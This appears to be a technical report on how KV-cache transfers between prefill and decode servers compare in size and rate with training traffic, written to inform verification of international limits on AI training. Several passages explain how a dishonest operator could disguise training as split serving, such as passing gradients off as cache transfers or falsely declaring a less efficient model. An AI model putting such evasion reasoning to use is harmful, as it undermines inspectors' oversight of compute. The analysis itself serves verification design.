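# KV-Cache Transfers Between Prefill and Decode Servers, and Whether They Can Be Mistaken for AI Training Traffic

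## Split serving, its network, and the inspection question

A large language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To answer a request, it first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer token by token, a phase called decode. Many large services now run the two phases on different machines. Engineers call this prefill–decode disaggregation; a shorter name is split serving.

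In split serving, prefill produces a large block of intermediate data, the KV cache, which the data center must copy to another machine for each request before decode can start. Training a model also moves large amounts of data between machines. If governments agree to limit training, inspectors may have to judge from network traffic whether a site is training a model or only serving one, and KV-cache copying could make the two harder to tell apart.

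### One request from prompt to answer

KV stands for keys and values. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes a key vector and a value vector for each token in each of its attention layers. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token against the stored keys and mixes in the corresponding values, which is how a word near the end of a document can depend on one at the start. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so serving software keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of cache management, describes prefill as the phase that writes the entries for every prompt token. Each decode step then reads the entire cache and appends one new key and value per layer.

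*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the platform behind Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, handles a request such as a question about a long uploaded contract. A scheduler picks the machine, or group of machines, for prefill and the machine for decode. If an earlier request began with the same text, such as an earlier question about the same contract, the prefill node loads the stored cache for that shared opening from the memory of other machines. It then computes the cache for the remaining tokens, in chunks if there are more of them than a set threshold, which is typically above 1,000.

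The software sends each layer's keys and values to the decode node as the prefill node computes them, so the cache transfer overlaps with the prefill computation. The data goes into the decode node's main memory. Once all of it has arrived, the decode node loads the cache onto its accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that run the model) and adds the request to the batch it is already answering. The user receives the answer as text, a few bytes per token. Reusing an old cache also means copying it across the network, so one request can cause two large transfers.

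In other systems, the receiving side starts the transfer. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the decode machines fetch each cache when they need it, and until then the cache stays in the memory of the prefill accelerators. Otherwise, a burst of prompts could flood the decode machines with caches they have no room for. Under both schemes the bytes travel from prefill to decode, but they leave at different times.

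### Why operators separate the phases

Prefill processes hundreds or thousands of tokens in parallel, so the chip uses each model weight it loads from memory in many calculations, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues found that a single 512-token prompt was enough to fully occupy an NVIDIA A100 running a 13-billion-parameter model. A decode step produces only one new token per request, but the chip still has to read the model's weights and the whole cache, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Li and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model reads about 1.5 petabytes of cache while generating 32,000 tokens after a 128,000-token prompt.

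On shared chips the two phases also delay each other. A prefill step usually takes much longer than a decode step, so when a new prompt joins a batch, every user in that batch who is partway through an answer has to wait. Operators track the time to the first token, which depends on prefill, and the time per token after that, which depends on decode. Zhong and colleagues measured how many requests per second one A100 could take while keeping 90% of requests within limits on both. A chip running both phases handled about 1.6, compared with 5.6 for one running only prefill and 10 for one running only decode. Two prefill chips feeding one decode chip could therefore handle 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per chip, roughly double the rate of a shared chip.

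That calculation leaves out the overhead of moving the cache. The full system included it and still served up to 7.4 times as many requests as the alternatives tested. But the test cluster had only 25-gigabit-per-second connections between machines, so in most experiments the software placed matching parts of the prefill and decode instances inside the same machine. The caches then moved over internal links and hardly used the network. The result supports separating the phases, but it is weaker evidence about what a split service looks like to someone monitoring the network.

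Splitting is also not always worthwhile. A competing method, chunked prefill, cuts a long prompt into pieces and interleaves them with decode steps, which reduces interference without any transfer. The gain from splitting also depends on prompt length. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* reports that, in tests of an 8-billion-parameter model on Amazon's cloud, splitting left throughput unchanged for 1,000-token prompts but raised it by 14% at 4,000 tokens and 22% at 8,000. It recommends keeping the phases together when prompts are short. A site that answers brief chat messages may therefore produce few or no cache transfers, while one that processes long documents or code has good reason to split the phases and so produce many.

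### From research papers to common practice

The design is about three years old. *Splitwise*, posted in November 2023, proposed running the phases on separate machines and sending the cache between them over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. Qin and colleagues' first report on *Mooncake*, in June 2024, described a split system already at work in a commercial product. The conference version of *DistServe* followed in July 2024. In slides for a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, the Mooncake team dates the release of its code to November 2024 and names Alibaba and Ant Finance as adopters. By early 2025, Mooncake ran across thousands of nodes and processed more than 100 billion tokens a day.

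By 2026, researchers treated split serving as the default. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls it the standard architecture for large-scale serving. *NetKV* (Ojewale, 2026) says that every major framework has adopted it and names four: the open-source serving engines vLLM and SGLang, and NVIDIA Dynamo and llm-d, which coordinate such engines across many machines. *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference deployment that serves the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with SGLang on 96 NVIDIA H100 chips.

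None of these works measures what share of requests uses split serving. Operators can run a framework that supports it without turning it on, and Moonshot has an interest in describing its own design as the norm. Still, a verification scheme should account for split serving, because any large operator can switch it on with widely available software.

### The network between the machines

Network engineers call traffic between machines inside a data center "east-west" and traffic with the outside world "north-south." A user's prompt and the answer are small north-south transfers, while the cache transfer is east-west and can be gigabytes in size.

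Ordinary networking would be too slow for the cache transfer because the processor at each end handles the data and copies it through main memory. With remote direct memory access, or RDMA, the network card reads or writes the other machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. In the fastest configurations, it accesses accelerator memory directly. llm-d's *Remote Direct Memory Access (RDMA) and Networking Configuration* describes how this works with vLLM. The decode server issues a read, and its network card pulls cache blocks from the prefill accelerator's memory while the prefill software takes no active part. A program that monitors only the operating system's network traffic would probably miss the transfer, but counters on the network card or in the switch would register it.

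NVIDIA gives a sense of what RDMA is worth. When a test deployment fell back to TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, users would have waited about 98 seconds for the first token. With RDMA the guide expects the transfer to add less than a second. It lists these typical speeds for the available links:

| Link | Where it runs | Speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Directly between accelerators | 450–900 |
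| InfiniBand with RDMA | Between machines | 20–50 |
| Ethernet with RDMA | Between machines | 10–25 |
| TCP | Between machines | 1–3 |

The large difference is between the first row and the rest. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct chip-to-chip connection, joins the accelerators in one server, and in newer systems all those in one rack. Data going further passes through a network card to the rack's switch, then through a second layer of switches to another rack. Capacity usually falls along the way. In the simulated cluster that Ojewale used, machines in the same rack could exchange 25 to 100 gigabits per second (100 gigabits is 12.5 gigabytes), while machines in different pods, which are groups of accelerators with fast internal links, could exchange only 5 to 12. The connection between pods is a natural place to put a limit or a meter.

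Cache transfers do not always use the fastest available link. According to NVIDIA's guide, cloud software commonly runs the prefill and decode programs in isolated containers, and NVLink cannot connect one container to another. The cache therefore goes through network cards even when both programs run on the same server. Dense models, in which every attention layer keeps a full cache, also produce so much cache data that both phases have to share a single RDMA network, usually within one building. *Prefill-as-a-Service* attempts to relax this requirement for newer models with smaller caches by sending some transfers between data centers.

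The equipment reveals little about whether a site is training models or serving them. Mooncake runs on standard servers with a 100 to 400 Gbps network card for each accelerator. Lin and colleagues, who want to improve RDMA-over-Ethernet networks for cache transfers, cite Meta's distributed training network as an example of that kind of network. Split serving needs a fast RDMA network, so finding one at a site whose operator claims only to serve models does not contradict the claim.

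### What training sends

Training adjusts a model's weights in repeated steps. At each step, the system runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error, and works backward through the layers to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. Training a large model in a reasonable time takes thousands of accelerators, and engineers divide the work among them in several ways that produce different network traffic.

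The simplest is data parallelism. Several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch, so each computes a different gradient. Before the next step, the copies must combine their gradients through an all-reduce, a collective operation that sums the data held by many machines and gives each of them the result. This exchange is the gradient traffic. Its size depends on the size of the model, because the gradient holds one number per parameter, however much text the batch contained (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *The Life of a Token*). Some training software also splits the weights across the machines, which then have to gather them again during every step.

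Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the batch. One group of machines holds the first layers, the next group holds the layers after those, and so on. Each stage passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. In training, the last stage computes the error, and gradients then flow back through the stages. A serving system can also use a pipeline. Its activations flow forward as in training, but no gradients flow back.

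A third method, tensor parallelism, splits the calculations inside a single layer. As Li and colleagues note, it needs so much communication that operators usually keep it within one server. There it runs over NVLink in both training and serving. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that traffic inside a server or pod may not be useful for telling training from serving, because both benefit from this kind of parallelism. That makes the slower links between servers and between pods more important to inspect, and cache transfers use those same links.

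### What the verifier sees, and how it can be wrong

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work, if world leaders agree to halt or limit AI development, each side will need evidence that the others are keeping to the agreement. One goal it discusses is verifying that known chips are not doing large-scale training. This involves an operator, who runs the data center, and a verifier, who checks what the operator uses it for and cannot simply take the operator's word.

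The most thorough approach would examine the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures, hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves a data center, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches the record. This would be demanding for both sides, because the traffic contains users' conversations and perhaps the model's weights. A less intrusive alternative is to inspect only metadata, such as flow records. A flow record logs a transfer's source, destination, start time, size and duration, but not its content.

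Real metadata can be less detailed than that. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that one organization used to develop language models, relied partly on byte counters in the switches. The counters added up all the traffic in a pod, so a second job on neighboring machines inflated the figures for the first. Readings came once a minute, too infrequent to show the sub-second bursts of training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps at several levels, from the connections of a single chip to the switches between racks, and warns that taps further from the chip capture less and may be less useful for verification.

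Metadata would be enough to distinguish serving from training if the two differed enough in traffic volume. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) argue in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that they do. Copies of a model have to exchange gradients during training, whereas in serving each node receives its tokens and produces its answer without depending on any other node. An inspector could therefore cap or watch the traffic between nodes. The argument holds when one node handles a request from start to finish, as in their test with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2. In a split service, the prefill node and the decode node each hold a copy of the model and exchange bulk data all day for a permitted purpose. The inspection question is whether a verifier who sees only sizes, times and addresses can still tell that exchange from training.

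A verifier can treat the inspection question as a statistical test. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) does this for a different signal, the electricity a site draws. The starting assumption is that the site runs its declared workload, serving, and the alternative is that it has replaced serving with training. The verifier can err by flagging serving as training (a false alarm) or by passing training as serving (a miss).

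Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a day of monitoring. In simulations, the power method of Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so an honest site would trigger about three alarms daily if each window counted separately. Their full-day test uses a much stricter rate of 0.1% per run. Between rival governments, each alarm means a demand for access or an accusation, and people will soon stop responding to a verifier that raises many alarms. Cache transfers increase the risk of false alarms wherever the test treats heavy traffic between machines as a sign of training.

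Missing a training run defeats the purpose of the agreement, and the operator may be trying to hide one. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state can be the only customer of its own data centers and break one large training job into smaller, innocent-looking ones. Some training methods also exchange gradients only once every several hundred steps. Once the verifier accepts that a serving site may send gigabytes between machines, such an operator can declare a split service and pass off gradients as KV-cache transfers.

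A verifier that raises its traffic threshold to allow for cache transfers will accuse fewer honest sites but miss more training. To reduce both errors at once, it needs a property of the traffic that differs between cache transfers and training and that a dishonest operator cannot easily fake.

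## How many bytes a cache transfer moves

Size is one feature that might distinguish KV-cache transfers from training traffic. Anyone who knows a model's design and the length of a prompt can calculate the size of the KV cache, which ranges from a few megabytes to tens of gigabytes for current models.

### The size formula

Each attention layer works through several parallel units called heads. For every token, a head with its own cache stores one key vector and one value vector, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each vector. The size of a request's KV cache is therefore:

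2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The formula includes a 2 because the cache stores both a key and a value. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, applies the formula to a dense model with 70 billion parameters. The model has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 16 bits (2 bytes). One token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte. A 4,096-token prompt produces 1.34 GB of cache, and an 8,192-token prompt 2.68 GB.

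That model actually has 64 heads per layer, but each group of eight shares one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. Without this sharing, the cache would be eight times as large. Sharing can give a large model a smaller cache than a much smaller model that lacks it. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), a 128,000-token prompt takes 104.9 GB in Llama 2 13B, an older model without shared keys and values, but only 41.9 GB in Llama 3 70B. Llama 3.1 405B needs 66.1 GB, about 1.6 times as much as the 70B model, although it has almost six times as many parameters. A model's parameter count, which determines the size of its gradients, therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of its cache transfers.

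Real transfers should stay close to the calculated size. In *Performance Comparison Of Transport Mechanisms For LLM KVCache Transfers*, Hadi Salim, Bitar and colleagues profiled three models on H100 GPUs to check a per-layer version of the formula, then used it to generate realistic test traffic. They note that vLLM usually stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so a transfer rounds up to a whole number of blocks. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this adds at most 5.2 MB. With the packet format in the IETF draft, headers add less than 2%.

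### Attention designs with smaller caches

The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the cache with multi-head latent attention. Each layer stores one compressed vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values of all its heads from that vector. The vector has 512 numbers, and another 64 numbers encode the token's position. The cache size is then layers × (512 + 64) × tokens × bytes per number, without the factor of 2 or the number of heads. With 61 layers and 16-bit numbers, DeepSeek-V3 needs 70,272 bytes per token, or 0.58 GB for 8,192 tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB per token with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model with a conventional cache.

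This smaller figure depends on the serving software as well as the model. *KV-LTM* (2026) points out that some software may cache the decompressed keys and values of every head instead of the compressed vector, which makes the cache much larger. A verifier therefore needs to know how the operator has configured its software to predict transfer sizes.

Hybrid models shrink the cache further by using full attention in only a few layers. The other layers summarize the text so far in a state of fixed size. Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, uses the latent form of full attention in 7 of its 27 layers. Its cache grows by 7 × 576 × 2 = 8,064 bytes per token, about a fortieth of the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model.

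The fixed-size states still have to cross the network, and for short prompts they can make up most of the transfer. *Prefill-as-a-Service* lists cache sizes for an internal Moonshot hybrid with one trillion parameters: 191 MiB (a unit about 5% larger than a megabyte) at 1K tokens, 309 MiB at 8K, 701 MiB at 32K and 2,316 MiB at 128K. These sizes fit a fixed 180 MB or so plus about 17 KB per token. Even a very short prompt would therefore require a transfer of almost 200 MB, so a verifier watching such a site should see few cache transfers smaller than that.

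Other models, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, use a sliding window in some layers. These layers keep only the most recent tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing once the prompt exceeds the window. Hadi Salim and colleagues found that Gemma 4 moved much less data than Qwen3 32B or a 128-billion-parameter Mistral model. The Qwen and Mistral models send the same amount of data per layer but have different numbers of layers, so a verifier could not tell them apart from the size of a single layer's transfer.

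The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combine several of these savings. Some layers merge the cache of every 4 tokens into one entry, and others merge every 128. At one million tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs a cache 10% the size of its predecessor V3.2's. The published layer counts and number formats imply roughly 5 KB per token, or 5 GB for a prompt of one million tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token for a model with 552 billion parameters, about a quarter of what the earlier V4-Flash needed and 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. This number can be reproduced from the published design. Only 4 of the 40 layers create a long-range cache, and the others reuse it or look only at nearby tokens. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for each token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes,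 of which 288 hold 512 four-bit numbers and their scale factors and 68 hold a short key that helps later tokens find the entry. At 2.5 entries per token, that makes 890 bytes. The model also keeps an uncompressed window of the last 128 tokens, which adds a few megabytes to each request.

The table leaves out all such fixed-size parts. It assumes 16-bit numbers except for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Model | Attention | Bytes per token | Cache at 8,192 tokens | Cache at 128,000 tokens | Prompt length that yields 2 GB |
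|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516,096 | 4.2 GB | 66 GB | 3,900 tokens |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grouped-query | 327,680 | 2.7 GB | 42 GB | 6,100 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grouped-query | 131,072 | 1.1 GB | 17 GB | 15,300 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70,272 | 0.58 GB | 9.0 GB | 28,500 tokens |
| Kimi Linear 48B | Hybrid with latent | 8,064 | 0.07 GB | 1.0 GB | 248,000 tokens |
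| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed, shared between layers | 890 | 0.007 GB | 0.11 GB | 2.2 million tokens |

### From size to rate

The traffic these caches cause also depends on how quickly the prefill machines process prompts. *Prefill-as-a-Service* defines KV throughput as the size of a request's cache divided by its prefill time. This is the average rate at which one instance (one running copy of the model) must send data for transfers to keep up with the computation.

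The researchers measured six models, each on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The results are in gigabits per second, and eight gigabits make one gigabyte.

| Model | Attention | 1K tokens | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Dense | 4.94 | 32.87 | 59.93 | 47.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | Dense | 4.12 | 22.42 | 33.35 | 21.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 4.13 | 6.28 | 8.25 | 7.47 |
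| MiMo-V2-Flash | Hybrid | 0.82 | 2.85 | 4.66 | 4.71 |
| Kimi Linear | Hybrid | 1.19 | 2.29 | 3.87 | 4.88 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid | 7.27 | 4.47 | 2.59 | 1.46 |

At 1K tokens, the two groups' rates overlap, and a hybrid model has the highest rate. At 32K tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produces 7.5 gigabytes of cache per second, 23 times as much as Ring-2.5-1T, which has more than four times as many parameters.

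A prefill cluster with 512 GPUs has room for 64 such instances. If all of them are busy with 32K-token prompts, the cluster sends 3.8 terabits per second for MiniMax-M2.5, 2.1 terabits for Qwen3-235B and about 170 gigabits for Ring-2.5-1T. These totals are the single-server measurements multiplied by 64, and nobody measured a cluster of that size. Real clusters also have idle periods and shorter prompts. Still, the gap between the models explains why dense models need one shared fast network, while Ring-2.5-1T's traffic would fit on a link between data centers.

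For the dense models, the rate at which prefill produces cache peaks at 32K tokens and then falls. Fixed overhead takes up much of the prefill time for a short prompt, so doubling the prompt doubles the cache in less than twice the time. For very long prompts, most of the time goes to attention to earlier tokens, which grows with the square of the prompt length, while the cache grows only linearly. If prefilling n tokens takes a + bn + cn² seconds and produces kn bytes, the rate is k / (a/n + b + cn), which is highest at n = √(a/c).

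Between 32K and 128K tokens, the internal Moonshot hybrid's cache grows 3.3-fold but its prefill time grows fourfold, from 1.84 to 7.40 seconds, so the rate at which it produces cache data drops from 3.19 to 2.62 gigabits per second. Kimi Linear's rate is still rising at 128K because computation in most of its layers doesn't grow quadratically with prompt length. Ring-2.5-1T's rate falls from the start, probably because fixed-size states make up most of its cache when prompts are short. The longest prompts therefore cause the largest transfers, but not necessarily the most traffic per second.

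### What each GPU sends and receives

A meter on a single network card shows the traffic of one GPU, or a few. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Buzz*, a simulation study from NVIDIA, calculate how much bandwidth each GPU needs so that cache transfers do not slow the service. In simplified form:

Sending rate per prefill GPU = (cache per prompt × prompts in the batch) ÷ (prefill time × prefill GPUs)

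Receiving rate per decode GPU = (cache per prompt × requests in the batch) ÷ (time per output token × output tokens × decode GPUs)

The original formulas for cache size omit the factor of 2, so their bytes term must include both the key and the value (4 bytes in total with 16-bit numbers).

If an eight-GPU instance of the 70-billion-parameter model takes one second to prefill an 8,192-token prompt, each GPU has to send 2.68 ÷ 8 = 0.34 gigabytes per second. If eight decode GPUs answer 32 requests at a time, with 500 tokens per answer and 20 milliseconds per token, each batch takes ten seconds and each GPU receives 32 × 2.68 ÷ (10 × 8) = 1.07 gigabytes per second. About three prefill instances would keep this decode instance supplied. The prefill pool as a whole sends the same number of bytes as the decode pool receives, although the rates per GPU differ.

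Both formulas count only the GPUs that hold different parts of the cache. If an operator uses tensor parallelism to split a model with 8 KV heads across 16 GPUs, each part of the cache is stored twice. Depending on how the software fills the second copy, the network may carry up to twice the calculated size.

Longer prompts lower the required sending rate for the same reason they lower KV throughput. Longer answers lower the receiving rate because each request stays in the decode batch longer. In their DeepSeek-R1 simulations, Mitra and colleagues found that existing data-center networks had enough bandwidth for the transfers. Measurements on slower networks and with reused caches are less favorable.

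### Quantization, compression and selective transfer

Operators can shrink any cache through quantization, which stores its numbers in fewer bits. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 8-bit storage reduces the cache for 8,192 tokens from 2.68 GB to 1.34 GB. Four-bit storage reduces it to about 0.75 GB, slightly more than a quarter of the original, because the scale factors shared by groups of numbers also take up space. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps the numbers that encode position at 16 bits and stores the rest in 8, which nearly halves the total.

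An operator can also compress the cache for the transfer, but compressing and decompressing it takes time. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) cites a finding that compression is slower than sending the raw data once the link exceeds 50 to 110 gigabits per second. Large serving clusters often have 400 gigabits per second per GPU, so their operators have little reason to compress. Compression makes more sense on rented cloud servers with 10 to 35 gigabits per second, and researchers have tried formats of only 2 bits per number.

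Selective transfer changes the timing more than the volume. Attention tends to rely heavily on a small share of the tokens, and *SMARTGEN* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let decode start before the whole cache has arrived. The system first profiles a model to learn which positions in a prompt usually matter. During prefill, it pushes the entries at those positions to the decode machine. The decode machine fetches other entries when it needs them, and the rest follow while the network is idle. The wait for the second token of the answer was up to 4.3 times shorter. Because the system eventually delivers the entire cache, a verifier adding up the bytes over several minutes would see about the same total, except perhaps when an answer ends before the last entries arrive.

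### Prefixes that one side already holds

In a conversation or an agent's work session, each new prompt repeats everything before it and adds a little at the end, so most of the prompt is a reusable prefix. Whether reuse reduces traffic to the decode servers depends on which machine holds the prefix.

If the decode machine already holds the cache for the prompt's prefix, the prefill machine only has to send the cache for the new tokens. If only the prefill machine holds the prefix's cache, it skips most of the computation but still has to send the full cache, because the decode machine needs the keys and values of every token.

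With coding agents, the full cache is usually much larger than the part added at each step. Yoon and Yu use a trace of 4,300 sessions from 43 developers, in which the median step has a context of 66,700 tokens and the median new input is 1,100 tokens. With Llama 3.1 70B, the full cache for such a step is 21.9 GB, about 60 times the 0.36 GB for the new part. If the context grows to 66,000 tokens in 60 equal steps, a service that sends the whole cache at each step moves about 660 GB over the session, while one that sends only the additions moves about 22 GB.

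Deployed systems often send the full cache. According to Yoon and Yu, Mooncake and DeepSeek pick the least busy decode machine at every turn and copy the whole cache to it, and NVIDIA's Dynamo ignores stored prefixes when it chooses a decode machine. In test runs of llm-d with coding agents, about half of the cache on the decode side came from prefill machines. Operators can instead keep each session on the same decode machine, though in a simulated replay of this approach the prefix was still missing on 7.6% of turns. Operators have more reason to reduce transfers over slower links. *Prefill-as-a-Service* tracks where each prefix is stored and sends only the missing part between clusters.

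Reuse on the prefill side also makes KV throughput much higher, because the cache stays the same size while the prefill time shrinks. In the optical-network study, turns that moved to a new decode machine needed a median of 28.6 gigabytes per second (229 gigabits per second) from each H100 GPU. MiniMax-M2.5, which produced KV cache fastest in the H200 measurements, needs 7.5 gigabits per second per GPU when it computes a whole 32K-token prompt. The models and chips differ between the two cases, but reuse probably explains most of the thirtyfold gap.

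It also helps explain why transfers take longer than prefill in some measurements. Luo and colleagues found that transferring the cache for 48,000 tokens over a 25-gigabit link took about 6.5 times as long as the prefill when the prefill side already held 75% of the cache. For one application in Alibaba's production data, Yoon and Yu calculate that transfers typically took 1.1 times as long as prefill. When transfers are the slower step, a meter on the link measures the link's capacity rather than the model's KV throughput.

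This complicates verification because the operator can change its routing rule at any time. Two sites could serve the same model to the same users, yet one could move many times more cache traffic than the other, and both would have ordinary engineering reasons for their routing rules.

### Whether "multi-gigabyte" still holds in 2026

Engineers commonly describe cache transfers as multi-gigabyte, and the July 2026 IETF draft by Calabria and colleagues still describes them this way for a large prompt on a typical large model. This is right for dense models. The cache of a dense model with 70 billion parameters reaches 2 GB at only about 6,100 tokens. MiniMax-M2.5, released in 2026, still uses grouped-query attention in every layer. With DeepSeek-V3's latent attention, the cache for a short chat stays well below a gigabyte, but the cache for the median coding-agent context of 66,700 tokens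 is 4.7 GB.

For the most efficient recent designs, the description is mostly wrong. The cache for Moonshot's trillion-parameter hybrid exceeds 2 GB only above 100,000 tokens, and the cache for DeepSeek-V4-Pro does so only at around 400,000. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never reaches 2 GB, since a prompt of one million tokens, the longest it supports, produces 0.89 GB. The same coding-agent context takes only about 60 MB on this model. DeepSeek designed it this way because storing and moving the cache had become a major cost, and its competitors face the same cost. Longer prompts offset some of these savings, as agents now routinely work with contexts that few users would have typed by hand.

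All of these figures describe models with published designs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the attention designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot calculate the cache sizes of the most widely used services.

Cache transfers therefore have no single characteristic size. A verifier would need the operator to declare the model, the number format and the serving configuration, and could then check whether the observed bytes match the declared prompts. But an operator could make a false declaration to hide other traffic. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and less efficient design, produces 368 times as many bytes per token as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so an operator who falsely claimed to serve Llama could plausibly explain far more traffic.

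## Volume compared with gradients and pipeline activations

A large allowance for cache transfers helps a dishonest operator only if training traffic would fit inside it. A verifier can check this by calculating the size of the cache and the volume of training traffic from the model's design and how engineers divide the work, then comparing the two.

### What one training step sends

The usual all-reduce connects the GPUs that need the same sum in a ring. Each GPU cuts its gradient into as many pieces as the ring has members. The pieces travel around the ring, and each GPU adds its own numbers to whatever it receives, until every GPU holds one finished piece. Engineers call this half a reduce-scatter. In the other half, the all-gather, the finished pieces go around again until every GPU has all of them. *ZeRO* (2019), an early analysis of this traffic, counts about one full gradient's worth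 of data for each half. In the more exact version that Avesani and colleagues give, and with each copy of the model spread over several GPUs:

Bytes each GPU sends per step = 2 × (copies − 1) ÷ copies × parameters × bytes per number ÷ GPUs per copy

If a 70-billion-parameter model is trained with 16-bit gradients and each copy is split across 32 GPUs, each GPU holds 4.375 GB of gradients. It sends 6.56 GB per step if there are four copies, and close to 8.75 GB if there are many.

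A small experiment by Avesani and colleagues, which trained a GPT-2 model with about 128 million parameters on seven single-GPU machines with 10-gigabit links, allows a rough check of the formula. The formula predicts 0.44 GB per GPU, which takes 0.35 seconds at full link speed, and the measured exchange took 0.34 seconds. With two and four machines, the exchange was up to a fifth faster than predicted.

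Training that also splits the weights across GPUs sends more data. Under fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) and the similar ZeRO-3, the GPUs gather the weights before the forward pass, gather them again before the backward pass, and then reduce-scatter the gradients. Each GPU therefore makes three transfers of the model's size instead of two, or 13.1 GB in the example. *ZeRO++* (2023) reduces this traffic by sending the weights at half their size and the gradients at a quarter. It also keeps an extra copy of the weights inside each server so that the second gathering doesn't use the network. Traffic between servers drops from three times the model's size to 0.75 times, or 3.3 GB per GPU.

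Pipeline-activation traffic depends on the amount of text instead of the number of parameters. Each token's activation is a vector whose length is the model's hidden size, so for every boundary between two stages:

Bytes forward = tokens × hidden size × bytes per number

In training, an equal number of bytes comes back as gradients. *Breaking the Duplex Barrier* (2026), a study of optical switching for training clusters, uses a hidden size of 8,192 for a 70-billion-parameter model. At that size, training on a sequence of 8,192 tokens sends 134 MB across the boundary in each direction. Engineers normally split the batch into small pieces to keep all stages busy, which makes each message smaller but doesn't change the total number of bytes.

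Two configuration choices do change the total. One is interleaving, which *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as giving each GPU several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. With four groups per GPU, data crosses between machines about four times as often. The other is how a stage split across eight GPUs sends its activation to the next stage. In Li and colleagues' formula, each of the eight sends the whole activation to its counterpart, while *Breaking the Duplex Barrier* assumes that the eight together send only one copy.

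### Bytes per token

For each token, the 70-billion-parameter model sends 16,384 bytes forward across a pipeline boundary and stores 327,680 bytes in the KV cache. The boundary carries the output of one layer, while the cache holds a key and a value vector from each of 80 layers. Each group of eight query heads shares keys and values, so these vectors are an eighth of the hidden size, and the cache is 2 × 80 ÷ 8 = 20 times as large as the boundary transfer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ratio is about 16.

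This comparison favors the verifier more than it should, because it counts one boundary in one direction. Counting the gradients sent back halves the factor to 10. A copy with four pipeline stages has three boundaries, which together carry 98,304 bytes per token in both directions, a little less than a third of the cache. If that pipeline interleaves four groups of layers per GPU, each token crosses between machines 15 times in each direction, for a total of 491,520 bytes, or 1.5 times the size of the cache.

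With latent attention, the gap is small. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts that model's hidden size at roughly 7,000, so each token produces about 14 KB of traffic across a boundary, compared with 70 KB of cache. The cache is five times larger, or two and a half times larger if return traffic is included. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cache is the smaller of the two. It grows by only 890 bytes per token, while even the smallest hidden size that Avesani and colleagues list as typical, 768, produces 1,536 bytes at a boundary.

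*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, 2025) profiled vLLM with Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that each stage of a serving pipeline passes on two vectors of the hidden size per token. At a hidden size of 8,192, that is 32,768 bytes forward, the same amount a training pipeline sends forward and back combined. A meter that adds up both directions could not tell the two pipelines apart by their bytes per token.

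Gradient traffic per token depends on the batch size, because one exchange covers the whole batch. When there are many copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, each sends 280 GB per step. If a copy processes 280,000 tokens in that step, it sends 1 MB of gradients per token, about three times the size of the KV cache per token. At around 850,000 tokens per copy per step, the gradient traffic and the cache are the same size per token.

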